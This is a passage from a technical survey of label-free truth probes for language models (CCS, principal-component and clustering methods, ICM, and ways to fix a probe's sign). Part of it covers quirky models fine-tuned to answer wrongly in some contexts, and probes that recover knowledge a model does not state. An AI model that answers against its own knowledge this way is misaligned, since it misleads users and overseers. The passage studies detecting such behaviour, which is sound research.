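A linear probe cannot compute the product from the answer and the word. Its scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must both be positive, and its scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must both be negative. This is impossible because each pair of scores adds up to 2b, where b is the probe's bias. The probe can therefore read the product only if the model represents it as a separate direction.

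Some researchers were surprised that models represent XORs of arbitrary features. Marks (2024) questioned the idea in a forum exchange with Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, then tested it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of them negated, and trained linear probes on Llama 2 13B. The probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both, although the model has no obvious use for this combination.

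The baseline for an exclusive-or probe is 75 percent, because a probe that detects "at least one of the two" is right in three of four cases. In the discussion of the post, one researcher repeated the test on another model with product reviews and scored over 90 percent on each feature alone, but at most 75 percent on the combination. Another group beat the baseline in a small Pythia model only at the last layer and one stage of training. Exclusive-or directions therefore exist in some models, but perhaps not for every pair of features.

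Another participant expected such derived features to be weaker than basic ones, because they arise by accident or are less useful for prediction. This weakness would give less protection after centring, which removes the strong coordinate for the answer. The strong coordinate for the word cancels, so even a fairly weak product may be prominent among what remains.

The random-word results also varied across models and datasets. With topic classification on Chinchilla, the correct answer had the larger variance, and the principal-component probe still found it. The instruction-tuned T5 was more resistant too, although some of its CCS probes learned the word.

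### A character's opinion

Few real datasets contain words like "Banana" at random, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and randomly gave her the view that the review was positive or negative. They then added the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but the instruction-tuned model needed several.

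These results show that an inserted opinion can displace the correct answer, but not that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature for whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same results. That feature is also a product, in this case of Alice's word and the answer. The prompt also gives reason to expect the next speaker to agree with Alice, so the probes may partly reflect the answer that the text makes most likely.

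A third experiment avoided repeated words. In the prompt, Alice disliked capitalism and answered questions about the topic of a text, always wrongly if the topic was a company. The researchers then gave the model new texts, half of them about companies. They fixed each probe's sign using only the other topics, because a probe that followed Alice on companies might otherwise have been reversed and counted as correct there. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The principal-component and k-means probes stayed accurate.

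Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe consistently gave Alice's answers about companies, and the top principal component was right on all of those questions. When they asked Mistral the same questions directly, adding Alice's bias to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 96 percent to 39 percent. The label-free probes therefore recovered correct answers that the model did not give, as their designers had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the larger Chinchilla represents Alice's view more strongly.

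### The wording of the prompt

Even without a planted distractor, the result depends on how the researcher phrases the question. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second began by telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented the same instructions as addressed to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the two longer prompts gave better accuracy, especially for the principal-component and k-means probes. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

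Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and found too much variation between runs to draw conclusions, so they switched to CommonClaim, another set of statements that includes common misconceptions. On Mistral-7B, the top principal component scored 66 percent with the plain prompt and 79 percent with either of the other two prompts, while a probe trained with labels scored 81 percent with all three. The information was therefore just as available to a linear probe under the plain prompt, but harder for a label-free method to find.

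Farquhar and colleagues conclude that no principle determines which prompt reveals the model's knowledge. Their evidence is weaker on whether the less accurate probes tracked some other agent's beliefs, because low accuracy could also come from a mixture of features or from noise.

### Whether truth is one of a few prominent features

Burns's reply to the counting argument is that a model may represent only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and find out which one reflects the model's own knowledge. The number of assignments that satisfy the loss does not refute this, because hardly any correspond to something the model represents.

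Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would pass the negation test. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would be about as consistent under negation as the truth, and adding further consistency requirements would not necessarily exclude them. The argument is plausible, but their experiments do not measure how many such features there are. Schouten and Bloem provide the clearest evidence that there are few. Their eigenvalues for COPA suggested two candidates, one of which predicted the correct answers fairly well.

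Canavan and colleagues provide evidence on how prominent a rival feature must be to reduce accuracy. They took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. So most distractors may be harmless, as Burns's reply requires.

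Truth may still not be the most prominent feature. In the same study, the researchers used political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked whether they were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions combined many principal components, which supports considering several candidates instead of only the strongest. But these combinations were unreliable on the other datasets.

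Making a list won't help if truth is not salient at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. The researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, a criterion unrelated to the model's idea of quality, and the method did no better than chance. This shows that such a search can find only concepts that are already salient, though truth is surely more salient to a language model than this invented preference. Even if a short list includes truth, choosing from it requires outside information.

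### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the other features that pass the negation test before training. For each contrast pair, they average the two activations, and they sort these averages into clusters. Within each cluster, they centre the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.

In the banana example, the average of each pair is (0, 1, 0) or (0, −1, 0), so the clusters correspond exactly to the two words. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product coordinate is 1 for every text ending in "positive" and −1 for every text ending in "negative", so centring removes it. The truth coordinate survives because half of the reviews in the cluster are positive and half are negative. The method thus removes the unwanted feature through the same effect that makes unbalanced labels harmful.

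The table gives average accuracy on Mistral-7B in percent.

| Prompt | Top principal component | With clustering | CCS | With clustering | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal instructions | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
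| CommonClaim, Professor Smith | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Clustering works very well against random words. When Alice gives her opinion, it helps CCS but not the principal-component method. It doesn't help with prompt wording, because there is no separate group of texts to normalize. Results on five other models were broadly similar, except that clustering made probes of Phi-2 worse in the opinion experiment. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their own data and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

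The method needs the correct answers to be balanced within every cluster. If 90 percent of the "Banana" reviews were positive, centring that cluster would remove most of the truth signal along with the distractor. A more basic problem is that both members of a pair contain the same review, so their average can encode the review's sentiment. If the pairs were clustered by sentiment instead of by the added word, "positive" would be the correct answer throughout one cluster and "negative" throughout the other, and centring would remove the average difference between true and false texts. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information about the correct answer. They say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study, and a researcher without labels could not check it directly.

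## Choosing the sign without labels

The two groups of answers from a label-free probe can sometimes be identified as true and false without using any labels. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose doing this with the words "and" and "or". If statements A and B fall in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group containing "A and B" is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues say this is possible "in principle" but report no test of it.

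### An example with four statements

Suppose a probe puts "Paris is in France" (A) and "Cats are mammals" (C) in group 1, and "Paris is in Japan" (B) and "Cats are reptiles" (D) in group 2. The researcher joins the statements in pairs and runs the probe on the compound statements. If the model and the probe handle these correctly, the groups are as follows.

| Parts | Groups of the parts | Group of the "and" statement | Group of the "or" statement |
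|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, B | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every mixed pair gives an "and" statement in group 2, so group 2 is false. The last two rows alone can't show which group is false, because the compound falls in the same group as its parts whichever word joins them.

Single errors matter little because the researcher needs only one bit. If the probe were right on 70 percent of compound statements and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 of them would give the wrong sign less than once in 10,000 tries. Shared errors are more dangerous because the vote can't average them out. For example, the probe might give a low score to every sentence that starts with "It is the case both that", and the vote would then be unanimous but reflect only the wording.

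The usual remedy is to subtract the average of each type of sentence. This fails if all the "and" statements come from mixed pairs, because they are then all false and centring removes the evidence along with the effect of the wording. Adding pairs from the same group solves this. Suppose true statements score 1, false ones score −1, and the "and" wording lowers every score by 5. If group 1 is the true group, its pairs score −4, while mixed pairs and pairs from group 2 both score −6. This match shows that group 2 is false, and it remains after subtracting any constant from all the scores.

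The procedure can identify which group is true and which is false only if the probe tracks truth. If the probe tracks a character's opinions instead, the same vote would identify which statements that character believes.

### Why negation cannot do the same

If we swap the labels "true" and "false" on every statement, a statement and its negation still have opposite values, but the rule for "and" changes.

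| Rule for "and" | The same rule after exchanging true and false |
|---|---|
| True, true: true | False, false: false |
| True, false: false | False, true: true |
| False, false: false | True, true: true |

The right-hand column is the rule for "or". Logicians call this De Morgan duality, after the law that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "(not A) or (not B)".

If a set of rules stays the same when true and false are swapped, it permits the reverse of every labelling it permits. Such rules cannot determine the sign, however many there are. They include the rule that paraphrases have the same value and the rule that exactly one of two answers is correct.

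Knowing that a language has words for both "and" and "or" isn't enough either. A researcher studying a model of an unfamiliar language might know that one of two words means "and" and the other means "or", but not which is which. The researcher could then read group 1 as true and the first word as "and", or group 1 as false and the first word as "or", and both readings would fit every compound statement. Knowing which word means "and" anchors the sign.

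*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) points out that English speakers often read "or" as "one or the other but not both", as in "Would you like coffee or tea?" This makes no difference for mixed pairs, because exactly one part is true. But joining two true statements with "or" gives a true statement on the inclusive reading and a false one on the exclusive reading, so "and" is the safer word when a researcher includes pairs from the same group.

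A researcher could also build the connectives into the training objective. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss from a statement and its negation to any set of logically related events, with a penalty for probabilities that no consistent assignment could produce. Whether this fixes the sign depends on the constraint. Suppose a probe gives A a probability of 0.9, B 0.2, "A and B" 0.15 and "A or B" 0.95. The probabilities of A and B must have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B", and here both sums are 1.1. Reversing the probe gives 0.1, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.05, which also satisfy this constraint because both sums are 0.9. But "A and B" can never be more probable than A, and the reversed probe violates this by giving them 0.85 and 0.1.

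### Whether a probe works on compound statements

The method works only if the model computes whether the compound statement is true and represents the result along the same direction as for simple statements. Researchers have tested this mostly with probes trained on labels.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about six topics and tested them on "and" and "or" statements in Llama 3.1 8B. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on both types. They did worse on "or" than on "and" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations. Choosing a sign requires only that true compounds tend to score higher than false ones, so an AUROC just above 0.5 is enough, though it would be poor for a lie detector. The method may still fail in weaker models, since in Llama 2 7B true and false statements separated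 clearly only for the translations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found similar transfer in Llama 3 8B. A direction learned from simple statements and their negations also separated true from false compound statements, and adding compounds to the training data helped only marginally. The activations do seem to contain some information specific to compounds. After they removed the two main truth-related directions from the activations, a probe trained on simple statements about cities no longer transferred to other topics. Adding "and" statements to its training data restored transfer to compounds on other topics.

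These AUROC results leave open the possibility that a probe simply registers how many of a compound's parts are true, which matters for the sign. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), which follows Bürger and colleagues in building its test sets, describes drawing the two parts independently, with probabilities chosen so that half of the compounds are true. Each part is true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, in "or" statements and about 0.71 in "and" statements. The sets then have the following composition.

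| True parts | Share of the "and" set | Correct label | Share of the "or" set | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | True | 9% | True |
| One | 41% | False | 41% | True |
| Neither | 9% | False | 50% | False |

A probe that counted true parts would have an AUROC of 1 on each set, because every true compound has more true parts than any false one in the same set. But it would give "A and B" the same score as "A or B", so it could not show which group is true. The decisive test is whether one true and one false statement score higher when joined by "or" than by "and".

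Accuracy at a single threshold is closer to this test, because a counting probe would misclassify the mixed pairs in one of the two sets. Bürger and colleagues also trained a classifier on simple statements and applied it unchanged to both types of compound, where it was more accurate than logistic regression and CCS. This is encouraging, but the classifier also uses a second coordinate for whether a statement is negated, and that coordinate might respond to the wording of the compounds as well.

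The layer and the complexity of the compounds probably matter too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained directly on "and" statements about two cities were almost perfect from early to middle layers. When the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country, a truth direction appeared only in late layers. Two-part compounds are therefore a better choice than long chains.

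### The model's own answers

A researcher can also choose the sign using a language model's yes-or-no answers. Let u = g("yes") − g("no") be the difference between the unembeddings of the two words. If f(x) is the final embedding of a text that ends by asking whether a statement is true, then f(x)·u is the log odds that the model will answer "yes" instead of "no". The researcher can compute these log odds for many statements and choose the sign that makes the probe's scores rise with them.

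The log odds are the same in all equivalent models, because the linear maps A for f(x) and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ for u cancel in the inner product. The inner product of the probe's weights θ with u can change sign between equivalent models, because θ and u both change by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, so it can't be used to decide whether to reverse the probe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u is (1, −1), and a probe with θ = (5, 4) has an inner product of 1 with u. After the map A = (2 1; 0 1), θ and u become (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −1.5), and their inner product is −1. The probe's scores on texts can be compared with the log odds instead, because neither changes. In both models, the probe scores text 1 at 14 and text 2 at 3, and the log odds are 1 and −3, so text 1 ranks higher on both measures. Comparing scores also works for a probe on a middle layer, whose weights have no direct relation to the unembeddings.

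The model's answers can be much less accurate than the probe's and still determine its sign. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words, using Amazon reviews with the answer placed in the middle of the prompt. The model's outputs were correct 71.6 percent of the time, and CCS was correct 93.7 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 69 percent of questions under the correct sign and 31 percent under the wrong one, so a few hundred questions would be enough to tell the signs apart.

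GPT-J is a harder case because its calibrated answers and CCS both had low average accuracy. If their errors are independent, the two should agree on only 51.4 percent of questions on average, and a vote over 400 questions would select the correct sign about seven times in ten.

More questions would help GPT-J, but they cannot help when most of a model's answers are wrong, because the anchor then matches the probe to those wrong answers. When Laurito and colleagues put Alice's anti-capitalist bias in the prompt, most of Mistral-7B's answers about companies were wrong. Choosing the sign of the top principal component by agreement with those answers would have turned a perfect probe into one that was always wrong.

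A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the sign on neutral questions, where the model has no apparent reason to answer wrongly, and using the same sign on suspicious ones. This assumes that the direction means the same thing in both settings. It also makes the probe partly dependent on the model's outputs, which label-free probes were meant to avoid, although the outputs contribute only one bit, the sign.

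### Assuming that most sources beat chance

Statisticians face the same sign problem when they combine advisers of unknown reliability. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, consider M classifiers that each answer 1 or −1 to the same questions. They measure classifier i by its balanced accuracy πᵢ, the average of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is 1 and on those whose correct answer is −1. If the classifiers' errors are independent given the correct answer, the covariance between any two of them is

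qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

where b is the share of questions with the answer 1 minus the share with the answer −1. The factor 2πᵢ − 1 is zero for a classifier that guesses. Apart from its diagonal, the covariance matrix is the product of one vector with itself, so its leading eigenvector, once the diagonal has been filled in to match, ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy without any labels.

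Suppose three classifiers have balanced accuracies π of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and b is known to be zero. The values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and their pairwise products give the covariances 0.48, −0.16 and −0.12. But −0.8, −0.6 and 0.2 give the same covariances, so the accuracies might also be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Exchanging true and false replaces every π with 1 − π, which changes the sign of both factors in each product. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most classifiers are better than random, which here selects the first solution.

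The assumption that most sources beat chance is reasonable only for sources whose answers already have a meaning, such as human annotators or language models that answer in words. There is no reason to expect it to hold for additional CCS probes, since each has an arbitrary sign. A researcher could include an unsigned probe alongside the annotators or language models and read its sign from the eigenvector, where a probe with the wrong sign would have a negative entry.

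Independence is the more doubtful assumption for language models, because models trained on similar text are likely to share misconceptions. Parisi and colleagues study a related problem in which a "cartel" of classifiers predicts a target other than the truth. The covariance matrix then has two important eigenvectors instead of one. They find the method robust to a small enough cartel, but a tightly coordinated cartel can degrade the results without being large.

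For example, suppose the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth and b is zero. Ten honest classifiers with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 produce an eigenvalue of 10 · 0.4² = 1.6. Three cartel members that match their target with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 produce an eigenvalue of 3 · 0.9² = 2.43. The leading eigenvector therefore describes the cartel, even though ten of the 13 classifiers are honest. Shared errors among language models could have the same effect without any intention to deceive.

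### Internal coherence maximization

The method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested without success on poems about the sun is internal coherence maximization (ICM). It works with a model's outputs instead of its activations, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it finds. Each prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". The score of a label set is

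α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and α a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others.

If the model only imitated the pattern in the other examples, it could predict fully reversed labels just as well as correct ones. In the paper's illustration, two claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The other two claims are the opposites. Labelling the first two true and the others false fits a single concept, but so does the reverse. The model gives the first labelling a higher probability because it has learned the ordinary meaning of "True". Even a small difference in probability per claim adds up over many claims. If the model predicted each correct label with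 probability 0.9 and each reversed one with 0.8, the summed log probabilities for 100 claims would differ by 100 · ln(0.9/0.8), or about 11.8.

The consistency rules sometimes help determine the sign too. For mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Two different wrong answers can both be labelled "False", but reversing the labels makes both "True", which violates the rule, so this rule is not symmetric, unlike the negation rule in CCS. For Alpaca, a dataset that compares responses from AI assistants, the rule is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Correct labels and fully reversed labels both satisfy this rule, so it does not determine the sign.

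Alpaca is therefore a useful test of the label words. ICM agreed with the reference labels 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for training on human labels. A reversed run would have scored about 32 percent, and the results varied by only 0.7 points between runs, so no run can have been reversed. On TruthfulQA, removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse, which also suggests that ICM's results depend mostly on the label words. For CCS, the researchers had to take the better of the two signs, and even with the best layer it reached only 53 percent on Alpaca.

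The search can still start badly, because ICM normally begins with about eight random labels. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately, as one would expect if the label words pull the search back towards the right sign. Starting with random labels on the entire dataset often trapped the search in a poor solution, perhaps because the model then had too many bad examples to imitate.

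*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats mutual predictability as an approximation to a joint score, in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. The meaning of "True" should matter most for the first labels, because the model has few or no examples to imitate. Mutual predictability always gives the model every other label, so it may favor the correct sign less strongly if the model readily imitates examples. Replacing "True" and "False" with two meaningless words would directly test how much the choice of sign depends on the words' meanings.

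The sign matters in practice because the researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its 5,000 training comparisons used the claim that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. Reversed labels would have made the reward model favour the worse response. But the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

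Like the unembeddings of "yes" and "no", the label words make the result depend on what the model expects people to write. Where most writers are wrong, the most predictable labels could repeat their mistake. TruthfulQA was designed to test for such mistakes, yet ICM reached 90.9 percent accuracy there with Llama 3.1 70B, close to the 92.0 percent from training on correct labels.

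## Choosing the sign with labelled examples

The most direct way to choose a probe's sign is to test the probe on a few statements whose truth values are known, and to reverse the sign if the probe gets most of them wrong. A handful of labels is often enough because there are only two signs to choose between.

### The majority vote

Suppose a probe with the correct sign would answer a share a of questions correctly, where a is above one half. Each labelled question is then a vote for the correct sign with probability a and a vote against it with probability 1 − a. With k independent labels, where k is odd, the majority picks the wrong sign with probability

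Σ C(k, j) aʲ(1 − a)ᵏ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to (k − 1)/2, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of k.

With a = 0.9 and three labels, the vote picks the wrong sign if the probe is wrong on all three questions, which has probability 0.001, or on exactly two, which has probability 3 · 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.027. The total is 2.8 percent. With a = 0.7 and five labels, the chance of a wrong sign is 16.3 percent. The table gives this chance in percent.

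| Accuracy under the correct sign | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels | 31 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 12.8 |
| 70% | 30 | 21.6 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

If a coin flip decides ties, an even number of labels is no better for choosing the sign than one label fewer. A contrast pair counts as one vote, because if its "Yes" text is true, its "No" text is false.

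Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, shows that the error shrinks exponentially. The chance of a wrong sign is at most

exp(−2k(a − ½)²).

The bound overestimates the number of labels needed. For a = 0.7, it gives 58 labels to bring the chance of choosing the wrong sign below 1 percent, but 31 are enough. A probe with an accuracy of 55 percent would need about 535 labels, but choosing the wrong sign would lower its accuracy only to 45 percent. A probe with a = 0.9 that gets its sign from three labels is right on 87.8 percent of questions on average.

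The labels don't have to be perfect either. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the probe's errors, the probe agrees with a label with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. For a = 0.9 and e = 0.2 this is 0.74, and the chance of choosing the wrong sign with five labels rises from 0.9 percent to about 11 percent. More labels would reduce that chance, but not if the questions were unrepresentative, for example if they were all about capital cities and the probe was reversed on that topic.

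### The theorem of Castelli and Cover

Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, studied a more general version of this problem. They asked how much labels help once unlabelled data have revealed two classes but not which is which. According to *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, they assume that the data come from two classes with densities f₁ and f₂, mixed in the proportions η and 1 − η. They also assume that the mixture is identifiable, so enough unlabelled data determine both densities and both proportions. Labels are then needed only to decide which component belongs to which class.

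A likelihood ratio test chooses between the two assignments by comparing how probable the labelled examples are under each. The theorem is that, as the number of labelled examples grows, the resulting classifier's error rate converges exponentially fast to the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

We can derive a rate from the standard bound for testing two hypotheses. Under one assignment, an example x with the first label has density ηf₁(x), and under the other it has density (1 − η)f₂(x). The test picks the wrong assignment with probability at most Bᵏ, where

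B = 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(f₁(x)f₂(x)) dx.

B is 1 only if the two classes have equal shares and identical densities, in which case labels do not help choose the sign. Otherwise B is below 1, and each additional label multiplies the bound by B.

The majority vote is the special case in which the test uses only the probe's answer to each question. If both classes are equally common and the probe has accuracy a on each class, B is 2√(a(1 − a)), which is 0.6 for a = 0.9 and about 0.92 for a = 0.7.

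Using the scores themselves, rather than only their signs, can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. With the correct sign, the probe is then right 84 percent of the time. A majority vote over three labelled statements picks the wrong sign in 6.8 percent of cases. The likelihood ratio test for these distributions adds the scores of the labelled true statements, subtracts those of the false ones and uses the sign of the total. With the same three labels, it picks the wrong sign in 4.2 percent of cases.

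Truth probes rarely meet the assumptions of the theorem. The survey calls the setting "quite restrictive", and the label-free objectives for truth probes are far from identifying two classes, since exponentially many splits can reach zero loss. A vote needs only an accuracy above one half, but it guarantees less than the theorem does. It finds the better of two orientations, which may still be a poor classifier.

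In a 1996 follow-up, Castelli and Cover no longer assumed that the mixing proportions are known. They took the two densities as given, but not which class each describes, and used the unlabelled data to estimate the proportions. Known proportions could also determine the sign. If someone knew that 70 percent of a set of statements were true, the larger of two well-separated groups would have to be the true one. This doesn't work for contrast pairs, because exactly half of their texts are true.

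### Accuracy and AUROC

Researchers usually choose the sign by accuracy or by AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues call the step "truth-disambiguation" and keep a probe's sign if its accuracy is above 0.5. Others reverse the probe if its AUROC on labelled examples is below 0.5, as EleutherAI did for VINC-S.

The accuracy and AUROC rules can disagree. Suppose three true statements score 0.1, 0.1 and −5, and three false ones score −0.1, −0.1 and 5. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly, so the accuracy rule keeps its sign. But a true statement scores higher than a false one in only four of the nine possible comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.44, so the AUROC rule reverses the sign. Such conflicts are most likely when a probe is weak or a few scores are extreme. The AUROC rule is safer when the threshold is in doubt, as it is when the labels are unbalanced.

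Whichever rule researchers use, they also have to decide where the labelled examples come from. Burns and colleagues used the test set. A stricter procedure is to choose the sign on one kind of data and keep it when testing on another.

### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) followed the stricter procedure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They created the Quirky Models benchmark, on which EleutherAI later tested VINC-S. The benchmark has 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and each dataset has a set of correct labels and a set of systematically wrong ones. For addition, the wrong rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For film and product sentiment, it checks whether a review contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

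The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. This produced 96 quirky models, which answer truthfully in Alice's contexts and make systematic errors in Bob's. Each dataset has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. The researchers define the easiest quarter of the questions as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

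In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, where the model happens to be truthful. For CCS and the top principal component, they always chose the sign using the source data, here Alice's easy questions. In practice they used Platt scaling, which they describe as nearly equivalent to the AUROC rule, although it occasionally selects the other sign.

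They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his contexts. In the main test these averaged 0.87 and 0.53, so a recovered share of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. Each probe used the earliest layer where its performance on the source data was close to its best.

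| Method | Alice to Bob, all difficulties | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All data to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
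| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Both label-free methods recovered about half of the gap in the main test, with an AUROC of about 0.71. The signs chosen on Alice's easy questions therefore mostly remained correct on Bob's hard ones, though this was not guaranteed. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that follows Bob's answers might have an AUROC of 0.1 against the correct labels. Choosing the sign on those same questions would turn this into 0.9 and make the probe look like an excellent truth probe. Choosing it on the source data would leave the AUROC at 0.1 and keep the failure visible.

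CCS and the top principal component rarely failed in this way. Across layers and models, their AUROC on Bob's hard questions closely followed their AUROC on Alice's easy ones, so a researcher could predict from the source data how well a probe would transfer. Probes trained with labels were more accurate but less predictable, and in later layers some of them switched to Bob's answers along with the model.

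The last column shows the most damaging result for label-free methods. In principle, these methods can train on every question, including those nobody can label. When the researchers tried this, CCS recovered only 15 percent of the gap, even though they still used Alice's labels to choose the sign. The paper concludes that the two methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". They seem to help because they tend to find directions that keep their meaning when the context changes.

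The wording of the prompts also matters, because it can lead training to the wrong direction, which choosing the correct sign cannot fix. On Mistral 7B, the researchers replaced their single template with a mixture of at least ten for each dataset. CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01 in the main test, and the top principal component fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while the five methods trained with labels still recovered between 70 and 83 percent of the gap.

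Even when the direction is right, one sign may not work for all statements, because some early-layer probes reverse on negated ones. Researchers should therefore check the sign on every kind of statement they have labels for.

### Choosing among several candidates

A researcher can also use labels to choose among several directions. Suppose the best of m candidate probes has accuracy a, and every other candidate has accuracy at most a − Δ. The researcher tests them all on the same k labelled examples and keeps the one with the most correct answers.

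To compare the best candidate with one rival, we can count 1 for each label on which only the best is right, −1 for each on which only the rival is right, and 0 for the rest. The average of these numbers is expected to be at least Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rival catches up or overtakes with probability at most exp(−kΔ²/2). Adding this up over all m − 1 rivals shows that the researcher fails to select the best candidate with probability at most

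(m − 1) exp(−kΔ²/2).

The probability of failure is therefore at most δ if

k ≥ (2/Δ²) ln((m − 1)/δ).

For a probe and its reversal, m is 2 and Δ is 2a − 1, which gives the earlier bound for the majority vote. The table shows how many labels are enough for a 99 percent chance of success, according to the bound.

| Candidates | Accuracy gap of 20 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
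| 2 | 231 | 922 | 3,685 |
| 8 | 328 | 1,311 | 5,241 |
| 1,024 | 577 | 2,308 | 9,229 |

Going from 2 candidates to 1,024 multiplies the number of labels needed by only 2.5, whereas halving the gap multiplies it by four. If the candidates are directions without signs, each counts as two, which adds about 140 labels at a gap of 10 points.

The logarithm helps little if the candidates are all the ways to split a set of questions. There are 2ⁿ ways to split n questions, so at a gap of 10 points the bound requires about 139 labels per question. Selecting by labels makes sense only after something else has shortened the list of candidates, such as a limit on which directions the model represents strongly.

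### Labels on which the candidates agree

A question's label helps to choose between two candidates only if they answer the question differently. If one candidate tracks the truth and another tracks what a typical person believes, and they differ on 2 percent of questions, then only about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen labels can separate them.

| Statement | Truth | Typical belief | Expert belief |
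|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True |
| Cats are reptiles | False | False | False |
| People use only 10 percent of their brains | False | True | False |
| A true statement that experts reject | True | False | False |

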